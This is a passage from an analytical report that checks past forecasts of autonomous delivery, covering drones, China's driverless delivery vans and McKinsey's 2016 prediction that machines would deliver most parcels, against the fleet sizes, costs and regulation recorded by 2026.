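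Zipline has extrapolated differently, from one metropolitan area to the whole country. According to Sataua, Zipline estimates that Americans already order 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year and would order 55 billion if the whole country ordered as people around Dallas and Fort Worth do. Demand elsewhere may well be lower, because Zipline chose to expand there first and the Dallas suburbs have mild winters and plenty of gardens where a drone can lower a parcel.

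Assuming steady growth can also make a forecast too low. PwC expected deliveries to rise by about 60 percent in 2026, but by the estimates above they rose fivefold, after US regulators relaxed their limits and Walmart's partners opened many more sites. Another year of such growth would bring about 27 million deliveries in 2027, more than the 22 million PwC forecast. Dina reports that Walmart has agreed to add 300 Zipline sites to the current 21, so rapid growth could continue, and PwC could still be right about later years despite being wrong about the first two.

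The companies are far more optimistic than PwC. Uber and Zipline aim for a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029, or 365 million a year, which is six times PwC's forecast for the whole world in 2029. To reach that rate from its July 2026 level, Zipline's deliveries would have to grow nearly fivefold every year.

### Why camera drones spread faster

Forecasters did not overestimate every kind of drone. In 2023 the FAA forecast that operators would register a total of 805,448 small commercial drones in the United States by the end of that year. In 2024 it reported that the actual total was 842,460, about 5 percent more. Its forecast of drones in active use was also slightly too low, at 349,000 compared with an actual figure of about 361,000.

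The FAA's forecast was much easier to make than Gartner's or PwC's, because the FAA was forecasting less than a year ahead and most of the drones in the total were already on its register. It predicted an increase of about 80,000 drones, but the actual increase was about 117,000, so it underestimated the growth by almost a third. The error in the total looks small only because the starting figure was large and well known.

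The FAA's forecasts over two years were nearly as accurate. In 2024 the agency forecast 1.03 million cumulative registrations and an active fleet of 371,000 for 2025. Its 2026 review puts the actual figures at 1.07 million and about 425,000. Both forecasts were again too low, though by far less than the agency's 2014 forecast.

Delivery accounts for only 0.07 percent of US commercial drones in 2023 in the Teal Group's table, while general photography and real estate account for 82 percent. Gartner identified part of the reason in its 2017 forecast. It found that regulations affected inspection drones less than people had expected, because these drones usually fly low and within three metres of the equipment they examine. But Gartner wrongly expected inspection to dominate the market.

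A drone can take photographs while its pilot stands nearby and watches it, a kind of flight US rules have allowed since 2016. It needs no launch site, remote control centre or place to drop off a parcel. It is also cheap. According to the FAA, nearly 90 percent of commercial drones are consumer-grade models, which cost about $1,500 on average.

The revenue from each flight matters even more. In the FAA's survey of operators who flew for work in 2025, those with one or two registered drones averaged 69 work flights that year. An estate agent might pay a photographer a few hundred dollars per flight, enough to cover the pilot's time and soon the drone as well. At Amazon's $4.99 a delivery, 69 flights would bring in $344. A delivery drone has to fly many times a day with very little human labour, so cheap and reliable camera drones were weak evidence that drone delivery would spread as quickly.

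## Driverless delivery vans in China

Driverless delivery vans have spread much faster than drones or sidewalk robots, almost entirely in China. A trade association counted 47,000 vans in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 10,000 in 2024, according to BCCCI's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge*, a reprint of a June 2026 China Daily article. But the vans typically take parcels only as far as a neighbourhood parcel station.

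### Fleets and parcels

The two largest makers are Neolix and Zelos (Jiushi in Chinese). Former Baidu and JD engineers founded Zelos in 2021. The figures below come from several organisations that count differently.

| | Neolix | Zelos | All makers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Just over 2,000 | About 2,000 | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Summer 2025 | 7,500 | | 15,000 |
| Around the end of 2025 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
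| March 2026 | 17,000 | 25,000 | 47,000 |
| July 2026 | 25,000 | | |

Xinhua reported the first two Neolix figures, and Neolix (2026) published the latest one. The first two Zelos figures come from Cheng's *Zelos achieves RMB 10 billion valuation after new fundraise and Cainiao fleet*. The 20,000 figure includes vans from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, whose van business merged into Zelos in January 2026. The national figure of 30,000 comes from a white paper by the Chinese research firm iResearch, *2025年中国无人城配车行业白皮书* (2026), and is lower than the two companies' combined total. Some of their vans are abroad, and customers may not have started using others yet.

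Estimates of market share are even less consistent. iResearch gives Neolix 51.6 percent of the vans that entered service in 2025, while the trade association gives Zelos 53.2 percent of the fleet in early 2026. Bai's *China Post orders record 7,000 driverless vans, Zelostech takes lead* puts Zelos above 70 percent. But every count shows that the fleet grew several times over in little more than a year.

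Express parcel companies use nearly 60 percent of the vans, according to the trade site CNMRA. ZTO Express had about 350 in late 2024 and more than 3,400 a year later, according to *ZTO Express (Cayman) Inc 2025 SR*, a summary of its sustainability report. J&T Express had more than 1,000, and China Post has ordered 7,000 over four years.

It is harder to establish how many parcels the vans carry, as reports range from about 100 to 2,400 per van per day. The Henan provincial government's *Over 6,000 autonomous delivery vehicles in operation across China* (2025) reports that more than 2,000 ZTO vans carried over 200,000 parcels a day, or about 100 each. BriefGlance's *ZTO Express* gives 8.2 million a day for 3,400 vans, or about 2,400 each. Shenzhen Government Online reported in July 2025 that the city's roughly 300 vans handled more than 100,000 orders a day, or about 330 each. China Daily's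 *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) reports that each van at one Hangzhou parcel station carries at least 1,500 parcels a day.

If 60 percent of the 47,000 vans carry parcels, there are about 28,000 parcel vans. CCPIT's *Nation's annual parcel volume hits nearly 200 billion* (2026) gives an official forecast of 214 billion parcels for 2026, or 586 million a day. Based on these figures, the vans' share would be as follows.

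| Parcels per van per day | Parcels per day | Share of China's parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (lower ZTO figure) | 2.8 million | 0.5% |
| 330 (Shenzhen) | 9 million | 1.6% |
| 1,500 (Hangzhou) | 42 million | 7% |

The fleet would carry 1 percent of parcels if each van carried only about 210 a day. The vans in Sichuan described earlier hold 600 to 800, so the fleet probably carries more than 1 percent. No drones or sidewalk robots carry close to that share in a market this large. But the vans carry these parcels for only part of the last mile, so they do not account for a material share of deliveries.

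### What the vans do

At a depot in Foshan, in southern China, a courier for YTO Express loads bags of parcels into a Neolix van and taps "depart" on a phone. The van drives 3 km to a parcel station, past traffic lights, over a speed bump and along a narrow lane. China Daily reports that the trip takes about 20 minutes, an average of about 9 km/h. Couriers used to make the trip on electric three-wheelers, and moving 1,000 parcels took at least two runs. The depot estimates that the van has cut couriers' shuttling time by about 40 percent and transfer costs by about 30 percent. The couriers now spend more time collecting parcels and delivering them to doors.

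In 2025 the State Post Bureau publicised the year's 180-billionth parcel, an electronic learning device for a customer in Shenzhen. As 青云 (2025) reported in *国家邮政局:我国快递年业务量首次突破1800亿件*, machines sorted it in a JD warehouse and a driverless van was to take it to the gate of the customer's housing compound. Even for this publicised delivery, a courier was to carry the parcel from the gate to the door.

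The vans have not automated the expensive part of last-mile delivery. Cheng reports that Zelos vans cut last-mile costs by around half, from 0.2 to 0.1 yuan per parcel, but that saving is about 8 percent of the 1.27 yuan per parcel that final delivery cost YTO in 2024, according to iResearch. Xinhua's *China uses autonomous vans and drones to boost rural delivery efficiency* (2026) gives a similar saving at a company in Shandong province, from 0.15 to 0.05 yuan. A saving of 0.1 yuan is still valuable in an industry that handles hundreds of millions of parcels a day on thin margins.

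### Prices and running costs

The Wire China reports that a driverless van cost more than 1 million yuan a few years ago and that some now sell for under 20,000 yuan (about $2,700). The lowest prices are misleading because both leading makers used to sell the hardware cheaply and charge separately for the software. iResearch puts the price of a mainstream van with no monthly fee at 125,000 yuan.

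| Monthly cost in yuan | Van with driver | Driverless van |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation over five years | 1,333 | 2,083 |
| Driver | 6,000 | 0 |
| Energy | 600 | 500 |
| Insurance and maintenance | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 8,233 | 2,583 |

This comparison understates the driverless van's cost because iResearch leaves out insurance, maintenance and remote supervision. If insurance and maintenance cost 300 yuan, as for the ordinary van, and a remote supervisor earns as much as a driver, the total with ten vans per supervisor would rise to 3,483 yuan, still 58 percent below the van with a driver. The saving would fall to 29 percent with two vans per supervisor and disappear with one.

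Buyers may also be paying less than the vans cost to develop and support. iResearch reports that only a few leading makers have begun to make a profit. Zelos says it breaks even before research and development costs, and would need about 50,000 vans to cover those too. David Yufei Chang, who runs a rival company, told The Wire China that many vans sell at unsustainably low prices. Tian Ye, a former strategy head at a Chinese van maker, argues that the economics must work because small subcontractors are spending their own money. Their purchases are good evidence that the vans are worth the price to them, but don't show that the price covers the makers' costs.

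### Why it worked in China

Low speed makes the driving much easier. iResearch gives a top speed of 40 km/h, and China Post limits its first vans in Shanghai to 20. Braking distance grows with the square of speed:

*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

If a van slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 3 metres to stop from 20 km/h, 12 metres from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 60 km/h. It also has no passengers to upset by braking hard or waiting at the kerb.

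Fixed routes reduce the number of edge cases. A van that drives the same 3 km several times a day meets the same awkward junction each time, so engineers can find the problem and fix it once. The operator can also refuse a route that is too difficult. A courier company can choose its routes because it decides where its depots and stations are, whereas a meal delivery company has to go wherever the customer is. Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026) reports that Shenzhen had 837 vans on 2,890 routes in July 2026.

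China opened its roads to driverless delivery vans city by city. Beijing issued the first permits in May 2021, and by mid-2025 more than 100 cities had opened roads to the vans. A cautious city could wait without holding up the others, whereas US drone companies all needed approval from the same national regulator. But operators must repeat the process in each city, and the terms vary. Guangzhou applies its speed and lane rules for non-motor vehicles, while Anhui province limited a company's first commercial deployment to five vehicles. iResearch reports that approval for main roads is still hard to get. A national regulation on road access and accident liability was due to take effect in July 2026.

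The car industry drove much of the fall in hardware costs. Lidar sensors, which use lasers to map a vehicle's surroundings, became common in Chinese passenger cars after 2021, and the price of a unit fell from nearly 4,000 yuan to under 1,000. The electric car industry also supplied batteries and chassis parts. Tian told The Wire China that the hardware for one van cost about $30,000 in 2021 and less than $10,000 by late 2025. In March 2026, according to CNMRA, Zelos signed a contract for 200,000 lidar units, many more than its fleet needs today.

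China also had high parcel volumes and pickup stations. The average person received more than 100 parcels in 2024, according to Nikkei Asia, and many customers were already used to collecting them nearby. A van can therefore carry a full load from one address to another. In a suburb where every parcel goes to a different door, it would have to stop dozens of times, and someone would have to unload it at each stop.

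Cheap labour did not keep driverless vans out of China, although McKinsey had expected low-wage countries to automate last. But it may explain why the vans go only as far as the station. Chang says a courier's short delivery costs less than 1 yuan, so a van can hardly undercut couriers on a route with many stops. Neolix's Will Zhao told Browning that demand for the vans is "a labour story before it's a technology story", referring mainly to driver shortages in the foreign markets where Neolix hopes to sell.

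### Accidents and remote workers

In late 2025, The Wire China found press and social media reports of more than a dozen accidents since the pandemic. Most were scrapes with cars or collisions with buses. In the most serious, a ZTO van knocked over a parked electric scooter and dragged it along the road. None of the reports mentioned injuries. An SF Express vehicle also followed its programmed route over peanuts and corn drying on the road, which a local courier would have known to avoid, and the villagers who had spread them there hit and kicked it.

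These reports give only a minimum number of accidents, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. Neolix's vans had driven about 200 million km by July 2026, twice the total the company announced in February. iResearch repeats a claim that Neolix's system makes errors 90 percent less often than human drivers have accidents, but the two rates are not comparable because many driving errors do not cause an accident.

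When a van meets an obstacle it cannot handle, it slows down and pulls over, and a remote worker intervenes. This is the cheapest of the three kinds of remote work described for sidewalk robots, and it suits a slow van with no passengers. The makers may still need a lot of this work. iResearch lists the high number of remote staff per vehicle among the industry's constraints, though it gives no supervision ratio and leaves these workers out of its cost comparison.

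### Earlier programmes and recent forecasts

China's internet companies were the first to work on driverless delivery but made little progress on their own. JD, Meituan and Cainiao all set up driverless vehicle departments around 2015. JD's team lost its core engineers, and its operations staff later turned to outside suppliers. Meituan's vehicles could not handle the unpredictable routes and tight deadlines of meal delivery. Cainiao concentrated on campuses and logistics hubs and, since the merger with Zelos, no longer makes vans.

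Start-ups settled on the depot-to-station route by trial and error. Former Baidu engineers founded Rino.ai in 2018, and it began with 30-minute deliveries for supermarkets and restaurants. Tian recalls that the company tried furniture delivery, police patrols and searches for gas leaks before settling on parcels. To predict the number of vans correctly, a forecaster in 2018 would have had to guess that the main customer would be a parcel depot.

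More recent forecasts are easier to score.

| Forecast or target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry alliance: nearly 40,000 vans shipped in the year | End of 2025 | About 22,000 entered service, a realised share of 55% |
| SF Express: 8,000 vans | 2025 | 1,800 in June 2025 |
| Soochow Securities: over 100,000 vans in service | End of 2026 | 47,000 in March, roughly on course |
| Industry alliance: 150,000 vans shipped in total | End of 2026 | Probably missed |
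| Neolix: 5,000 vans in the United Arab Emirates | End of 2026 | Hundreds by April |
| Industry alliance: 750,000 to 1.05 million shipped in total | 2030 | Open |
| iResearch: over 3.5 million in service | 2030 | Open |
| Neolix: ten million vans | 2035 | Open |

The first result is a little harsh, because some vans that makers shipped in 2025 had not entered service by the end of the year. Neolix's growth allows a rough estimate for the end of 2026. Its fleet grew by 8,000 between March and early July. If the other makers kept pace, the national fleet grew by about 22,000 over the same period, and two more quarters of such growth would bring it to about 113,000. That would meet Soochow's forecast but not the alliance's. These national forecasts did far better than Gartner's forecast of a million delivery drones, probably because the forecasters could start from thousands of working vans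 and signed orders.

The forecasts for 2030 and after are much more doubtful. At Hangzhou's 1,500 parcels per van per day, about 390,000 vans could carry every parcel in China from depot to station. At Shenzhen's 330, the same job would take 1.8 million. A fleet of 3.5 million, let alone ten million, would need a great deal of other work, such as supplying shops or carrying goods from wholesale markets. iResearch expects vans to do such work, but it calls its own forecast optimistic and rates the technology as less mature for shops than for parcels.

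### Nuro and the American road

The closest Western counterpart, the Californian company Nuro, gave up making its own delivery vehicles. Two former engineers from Google's self-driving project founded the company in 2016 to build small, slow vehicles, and it arranged for the Chinese carmaker BYD to mass-produce thousands of them. After several rounds of layoffs in 2022 and 2023, Nuro turned to licensing its self-driving software to others. A spokesperson told Nikkei Asia that the company still sees "strong potential" in delivery.

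Nuro had an agreement with BYD, so a lack of manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to explain its change of course. The Wire China's sources cite liability, differing local rules, and American investors' preference for the larger robotaxi market. The lack of neighbourhood parcel stations in the US probably mattered too. A US carrier that sent a driverless van to a residential street would still need a person to take each parcel to the door, and that person could drive the van.

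### Did the sceptics lose?

Driverless delivery vans now operate in ordinary traffic in hundreds of Chinese cities, for paying customers. The strongest sceptics, who concluded from Amazon's Scout or Nuro that driverless delivery on public roads was decades away, were wrong.

The companies succeeded by narrowing the task. Their vans do not deliver to doorsteps, visit unfamiliar addresses or use fast roads, and most do not serve impatient customers. The same technology had struggled when Meituan used it to deliver meals. Meituan has also narrowed the task for its drones, which fly to fixed docking stations. Chang, who once worked on Baidu's attempt to build one driving system for lorries, buses, street sweepers and vans, recalls that each vehicle and setting needed its own tuning. Automation spread first where a company could narrow the task and still have enough work to pay for the machine.

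A narrow task can also lead to a wider one. Neolix now sells vans that drive without a prepared map, and in Qingdao it works with the ride-hailing company Didi on a service that customers can order to an address they choose. China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026) describes a resident who scanned a code on the side of a van, took out beer, sausage and roasted nuts, and paid a delivery fee of 9.9 yuan ($1.44). This is much closer to the locker on wheels that McKinsey imagined in 2016.

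So far the wider task is also much less productive. By December 2025 the Qingdao service had more than 1,200 vans, and iResearch reports a record of just over 6,500 orders in a day. That is about five orders per van on the busiest day, compared with 1,500 parcels on an ordinary day in Hangzhou. One order can be a whole vanload of building materials, so five a day may be enough to pay for the van, but delivering a city's groceries at this rate would take a very large fleet.

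## McKinsey's forecast that machines would deliver 80 percent of parcels

In September 2016, Joerss and colleagues forecast that autonomous vehicles, including drones, would deliver 80 percent of all parcels and close to 100 percent of those going to consumers. Central to their forecast was a locker on wheels, which Qingdao's vans are beginning to resemble. They titled their chapter on timing "This vision will become reality within the next ten years", so the deadline passed in September 2026.

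### How McKinsey reached 80 percent

The forecast started from a survey of more than 4,700 consumers in China, Germany and the United States. About 70 percent preferred the cheapest form of home delivery. Another 23 percent would pay extra for same-day delivery, 5 percent wanted a guaranteed time window, and 2 percent would pay enough to have a parcel within two hours. The consultants then used a McKinsey cost model to compare seven ways of delivering a parcel, and gave each part of the market to the method that best combined low cost with what customers wanted:

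- Driverless vans with lockers (the AGVs described earlier) would deliver ordinary parcels everywhere, and same-day parcels in cities. Ordinary and time-window parcels would together make up 75 percent of consumer deliveries, or 50 to 60 million parcels a day in the US in 2025.
- Drones would deliver same-day and time-window parcels in the countryside and in towns of up to 50,000 people. That came to 13 percent of consumer parcels, or about 500 million a year in Germany. The US would need about 250,000 drones.
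- Bicycle couriers would handle the 2 percent of consumer deliveries that had to arrive within two hours.
- Human drivers would keep about 20 percent of all parcels, mainly large deliveries to businesses, and would still bring groceries.

Joerss and colleagues expected crowdsourced drivers, who sign up through an app and often use their own vehicles, to play only a minor role. They thought parcel lockers were unlikely to become widely used. They also wrote that parcel volumes in mature markets could double in ten years, to about 25 billion a year in the US and 5 billion in Germany.

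### The result in 2026

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | Realised share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion US parcels a year | About 24 billion | 97% |
| 5 billion German parcels a year | About 4.4 billion | 88% |
| Machines deliver 80% of parcels in high-wage countries | At most 0.04% in the US | 0.05% |
| 250,000 delivery drones in the US in 2025 | Probably 3,000 to 5,000 worldwide, a year later | 1 to 2% |
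| 500 million German parcels by drone in 2025 | 1.1 million consumer deliveries by drone worldwide | 0.2% at most |
| Crowdsourced drivers play a minor role | Roughly right for parcels, wrong for meals | |
| Parcel lockers do not take off | Many more lockers, but door delivery still dominates in Germany | |

The figure of 0.04 percent is an overestimate because it counts every drone and Starship delivery as a US parcel. Drones made roughly 5.5 million consumer deliveries worldwide in 2026, by the estimate given earlier, and Starship's robots may have made about 5 million if they doubled their 2025 total. Most of those orders were meals and groceries, and many were outside the US. Even counting all of them, machines delivered about 10 million orders, while 80 percent of US parcels would be 19 billion. The forecast is only three months late so far, because its deadline has just passed, but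 it was too high by a factor of about 1,900.

The drone fleet is harder to estimate than the number of deliveries. Drones made an average of about 15,000 consumer deliveries a day in 2026. If each drone made only one delivery a day, the global fleet would have been about 15,000 drones, which would raise the realised share to 6 percent.

China's driverless vans do not support the forecast, because they do not carry parcels all the way to the customer and Joerss and colleagues were writing about high-wage countries. Machines have done best in low-wage China and in Starship's grocery delivery in Finland, both cases where the consultants expected people to keep the work.

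The forecast about crowdsourcing was half right. Pitney Bowes, a US shipping-technology company, estimates in its *Parcel Shipping Index* (2026) that carriers outside the four largest handled 1.8 billion US parcels in 2025, or about 8 percent. Only some of these carriers are start-ups that use freelance drivers, although Amazon also pays freelancers to deliver some of its parcels. Joerss and colleagues expected companies to employ their own bicycle couriers to deliver meals, but self-employed couriers now make most of these deliveries for platforms such as DoorDash and Uber Eats.

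### Why demand was easier to forecast

McKinsey's forecast of parcel numbers was very accurate. Pitney Bowes counted 23.1 billion parcels in the US in 2025, or 67 per person, and expects about 24.2 billion in 2026 in its most likely scenario. FreightWaves' *Amazon overtakes US Postal Service as largest parcel carrier* reports a separate count by ShipMatrix of 91 million each weekday, or nearly 24 billion a year.

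The German total depends on which items are counted. BPEX's *Fairer Wettbewerb im Postsektor statt staatlicher Schutzschirme für die Deutsche Post/DHL*, a position paper from the carriers' trade association, gives about 4.4 billion courier, express and parcel items a year. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *DHL, DPD & Co.: Es werden mehr Pakete verschickt in Deutschland* gives 3.8 billion for parcels alone in 2025. Because McKinsey included domestic express items, the larger figure is the better comparison.

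A quantity that doubles in ten years grows by 7.2 percent a year. US volume was 11.5 billion parcels in 2016, and if it reaches 24.2 billion in 2026, it will have grown by 7.7 percent a year. The two rates are similar partly by luck, since growth jumped to 27 percent in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and was close to zero in 2022 and 2023.

Other forecasts of demand were less accurate. In 2021, after the pandemic surge, Pitney Bowes forecast 32 to 39 billion US parcels by 2026, which now looks 30 to 60 percent too high. It also reported that US volume in 2022 was 1.1 billion parcels above pre-pandemic forecasts, an error of about 5 percent. In 2020, McKinsey expected the world to send more than 100 billion parcels that year and thought the number could double by 2030. China alone handled nearly 199 billion in 2025.

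These errors range from 5 percent to a factor of about two, all much smaller than the error in the machine share. Anyone forecasting parcel demand in 2016 could start from the billions of parcels already being delivered, and online shopping was already increasing that number. The machine share started near zero, and its growth depended on a vehicle that nobody was selling yet.

Employment in the German industry also shows how few workers machines have replaced. Transport Journal (2025) reports that the industry employed 266,300 people in 2024, 2.2 percent more than the year before, while the number of items grew by 2.8 percent. BPEX now puts the workforce at 270,000. That is about 16,300 items per worker, compared with 16,100 in 2024. If machines had taken over most deliveries, items per worker should have risen steeply.

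### The saving of 40 percent

McKinsey based its case for driverless vans on a saving of 40 percent or more in last-mile costs at a wage of about EUR 20 an hour. Joerss and colleagues calculated that, in an industry with profit margins of 2 to 5 percent, a carrier could use this saving either to raise its margin by 15 to 20 percentage points or to cut its prices by 15 to 20 percent.

They did not publish the model, but two of its results give a rough idea of how much of the cost they attributed to labour. Set the cost of ordinary delivery at EUR 20 an hour to 100. The driverless van then costs 60. The saving disappears at a wage of EUR 10 to 12, so at about EUR 11 ordinary delivery must also cost 60. A wage cut of EUR 9 therefore lowers the cost by 40, or 4.4 for each euro, and at the full wage labour accounts for:

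20 × 4.4 ≈ 89 percent of the cost

At a wage of EUR 10 or 12 instead of 11, the answer is 80 or 100 percent, respectively. This assumes that the driverless van costs the same whatever the wage. Its supervisors must also be paid, so the true labour share in the model must have been a little higher.

The delivery vendors cited earlier put labour at only 50 to 60 percent of last-mile cost. If they are right, a carrier that eliminated drivers' pay and wanted to keep a 40 percent saving could spend only 10 to 20 percent of the original cost on supervisors and more expensive vehicles. But the vendors' figures are also uncertain, and McKinsey's *Technology delivered*, an article on the firm's 2018 report, puts total vehicle cost below 15 percent in dense networks, which is consistent with a high labour share.

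Joerss and colleagues defended the model by noting that its estimates had come within 5 percent of clients' real costs. This is good evidence that the model could estimate the cost of deliveries clients were already making. But no client had a fleet of driverless vans with lockers, so nobody could have checked that part of the model against real costs.

### What supervision costs

Joerss and colleagues gave no data for their assumption that one person could supervise eight to ten vans.

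An invented example shows how much the ratio matters. Drivers and supervisors each cost EUR 20 an hour. An ordinary van costs EUR 3.50 an hour, just under 15 percent of the total for van and driver, and a driverless van costs EUR 7. The driver delivers 15 parcels an hour. The last column shows the result if the driverless van delivers only eight.

| | Supervision per vehicle-hour | Total per vehicle-hour | Per parcel at 15 an hour | Per parcel at 8 an hour |
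|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van with driver | | €23.50 | €1.57 | |
| One supervisor per van | €20.00 | €27.00 | €1.80 | €3.38 |
| One supervisor for 3 vans | €6.67 | €13.67 | €0.91 | €1.71 |
| One supervisor for 10 vans | €2.00 | €9.00 | €0.60 | €1.13 |

With one supervisor per van, the carrier pays 15 percent more than it would with a driver. With three vans per supervisor, it saves 42 percent, about what McKinsey forecast, as long as the van is as fast as the driver. Going from three vans to ten saves only another EUR 4.67 per van per hour, because sharing a supervisor among three vans already cuts the supervision cost per van by two thirds.

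If the van is slower than the driver, however, whether it saves money depends on the supervision ratio. At eight parcels an hour, a van is still 28 percent cheaper than a driver if each supervisor oversees ten vans, but 9 percent more expensive if each oversees three. In this example, McKinsey's conclusion could hold with a poor supervision ratio or slow handovers, but not with both.

### The walk to the van

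A driver who makes 15 deliveries an hour spends four minutes on each, including the driving. If a driverless van also has to wait an average of three and a half minutes for each customer, it makes eight deliveries an hour. A customer may need that long to notice a message, put on shoes and come down from a third-floor flat. If the customer is out, a van with lockers has the same problem as Amazon's Scout.

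Joerss and colleagues had partial answers to this. The carrier would tell customers the exact arrival time, and a van with undelivered parcels could park in the neighbourhood overnight and serve as a locker. They also thought vans could deliver on Sundays in countries such as Germany, where the law bars most employees from working that day.

McKinsey's own survey gave reasons to doubt its forecast that machines would deliver almost every consumer parcel. "Well above 40 percent" of consumers said they would definitely or probably use a van with lockers, and the share was well above half among those aged 18 to 34. McKinsey could reply that most people choose on price and would accept the van once it was cheapest.

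The survey also suggests how large the discount would have to be. About half of respondents would choose a parcel locker over home delivery if it saved them EUR 3, RMB 20 or USD 3. According to Pitney Bowes, US carriers earned an average of $9.34 per parcel in 2025, so a price cut of 15 to 20 percent would be $1.40 to $1.87. A smaller discount might be enough for a van outside the house, which is more convenient than a locker a few streets away but still less convenient than delivery to the doorstep.

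McKinsey recognised this problem for groceries, where it expected that customers would still want somebody to carry crates upstairs. In the same report, it noted that more than 5 percent of parcels weigh between 15 and 30 kg, but it did not explain why customers would be happy to lift those out of a locker in the street.

In the survey, about 30 percent of US consumers but only about 15 percent of Chinese consumers said home delivery was very important to them. US consumers would therefore probably be less willing to use the parcel stations that China's driverless vans depend on.

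### The price, use and number of vans

The hourly cost of a van depends on how many hours it works. A driverless van that costs EUR 60,000, lasts five years and runs 300 days a year costs EUR 5 an hour, before energy and repairs, if it works eight hours a day. If it works three hours a day, it costs EUR 13.33 an hour. If most customers are home only in the evening, the van may spend much of the day parked. The extra cost would exceed what the carrier saves in the earlier example by going from three vans per supervisor to ten. But a van that works 16 hours a day, longer than any driver could, costs only EUR 2.50 an hour.

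McKinsey also seems to have underestimated the number of vans needed. It expected a company that wanted a large share of the market to need computer systems for "several thousand" vans and a couple of thousand people to supervise them. McKinsey forecast 55 million ordinary and time-window parcels a day in the US. If a company delivered a fifth of them with 5,000 vans, each van would have to hand over 2,200 parcels a day, or one every 39 seconds around the clock. At a more realistic 150 parcels per van a day, the company would need about 73,000 vans and, at ten vans per supervisor, more than 7,000 supervisors on duty at once.

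On the same assumption, the whole US segment would need about 370,000 vans, and no company was selling one in 2016. China had about 47,000 smaller and slower vans on the road in early 2026, five years after Beijing issued the first permits. US factories would have had to build far more vans in the same time.

### Carmakers and the law

Joerss and colleagues wrote that driverless vans could be profitable only if carriers kept human control to a minimum, but the law required human supervision even in field trials. They expected governments to remove this legal obstacle within ten years because large carmakers and technology companies had invested heavily and would push for new rules.

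According to McKinsey, in 2016 only US authorities had clearly said they wanted to permit broad public use of such vehicles. Europe, Japan, Korea and China had given no clear sign of how or when they would change their rules. But Chinese cities later opened their roads to large numbers of driverless delivery vans, while the US company Nuro gave up making them.

The pressure from carmakers may also have been poorly suited to delivery, because carmakers and technology companies mostly wanted to sell driverless cars and taxis. Rules for taxis do not settle whether a van may stop outside every house and wait for somebody to come out. A company without a working driverless delivery van also has little reason to lobby for one.

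### What a machine delivery costs now

McKinsey estimated that drones would cost about 10 percent more than ordinary delivery in rural areas. Available figures suggest a bigger gap. If the last mile costs half of US carriers' revenue per parcel, that is about $4.70 using the Pitney Bowes average, or $4.10 using the ShipMatrix average of $8.20 that FreightWaves reports. PwC put the cost of a drone delivery at $6 to $25 in 2024, roughly 1.3 to 6 times as much.

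This comparison is unfair to drones in two ways. Ordinary delivery costs more than average in the countryside, where McKinsey wanted to use drones, and US drone operators have become much busier since 2024, which lowers their cost per flight. The cost gap has probably narrowed, but a drone still carries only one parcel per flight.

For a sidewalk robot, the calculation depends on how busy it is:

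cost per delivery = cost per robot-hour ÷ deliveries per hour

Serve's direct cost was about $13 per robot-hour in mid-2026, which would be $13 per delivery at one delivery an hour and $4.33 at three. The robot would need to make almost three deliveries an hour to match the $4.70 for a parcel. Starship's robots average only slightly more than two deliveries a day, though Starship says each delivery costs $3 to $4 less than using a courier.

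Delivery machines can compete more easily on meals and groceries than on parcels because a courier costs much more per order than a parcel driver. The courier carries only one or two orders per trip and has to leave as soon as they are ready. McKinsey's model started from ordinary parcels, the largest market, but the machines were used mostly in smaller markets where labour costs more per order.

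### From a cheaper machine to adoption

McKinsey assigned each part of the market to the delivery method that came out best and assumed that carriers would use that method for nearly everything in it. Parcel lockers are a useful check on this assumption because they need no new technology. Carriers told BCG that lockers and shops save them 30 to 40 percent, almost as much as McKinsey expected from driverless vans. But dpa-AFX's *Immer mehr Paketautomaten, doch die Haustür-Abgabe dominiert* (2026) reports that door delivery still dominates in Germany, even though carriers have greatly expanded their locker networks. A saving of this size has not been enough to change how most customers receive their parcels.

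For driverless vans, several other things had to happen as well. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thought there was a 70 percent chance that each of the following would be true by 2026:

- vans cost as little as the model assumed
- one person can supervise eight of them
- the law allows them on most streets
- most customers will come out to them
- factories can make enough of them

If the five steps are independent and each has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A forecaster who thinks each step is likely should therefore still expect the whole forecast to fail. But the steps depend on each other, since a cheap and reliable van would make lawmakers and manufacturers more willing to act. This dependence raises the chance that all five succeed together, but one failure, such as a van that needs constant supervision, can also make the others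 less likely to succeed.

Carriers' behaviour is also evidence about the saving. Vehicles account for less than 15 percent of last-mile cost, so a carrier that could save 40 percent would have reason to replace working vans early. No large carrier in the US or Germany has converted its fleet, so the saving was presumably not available. Forecasters who model the cost of a future machine do not yet have this evidence.

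### The 2018 revision

Two years later, McKinsey was more cautious about the dates, although it wrote that technology was developing faster than expected. It forecast that semiautonomous vans, which follow a delivery worker along the street, would be the next trend within three to five years. It expected vans that needed no delivery worker on board or alongside within five to ten years, and robots that brought parcels to the front door only after 2030. The firm did not expect full deployment of driverless fleets until "well into the 2020s".

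The 2016 forecast had assumed that customers would walk to the vehicle to collect their parcels. The revision treated driving to the house and covering the "last ten yards" to the door as separate problems, and forecast that the second would take longer to solve. It also lowered the estimated saving in cities from 40 percent or more to between 10 and 40 percent.

The semiautonomous van is a curious addition, because in 2016 Joerss and colleagues had considered a similar vehicle, with the worker on board, and doubted that the time saved would pay for the extra equipment. The 2018 version saved time on driving and parking instead of on paperwork, but carriers had not adopted it in significant numbers by 2023, so this forecast failed. The forecast about vans without staff remains open until 2028, and China's vans arguably meet it already for the trip from the depot to the station.

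McKinsey continued to urge companies to act quickly, telling them that the next two to three years would probably determine the winners. It estimated that autonomous technology could save EUR 20 to 25 billion a year in developed economies, more than the carriers' combined profits there. By 2020 McKinsey was more open about its doubts on drones, and it published a debate between two professionals on whether delivery drones would scale by 2030.

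### How much of the forecast can be defended

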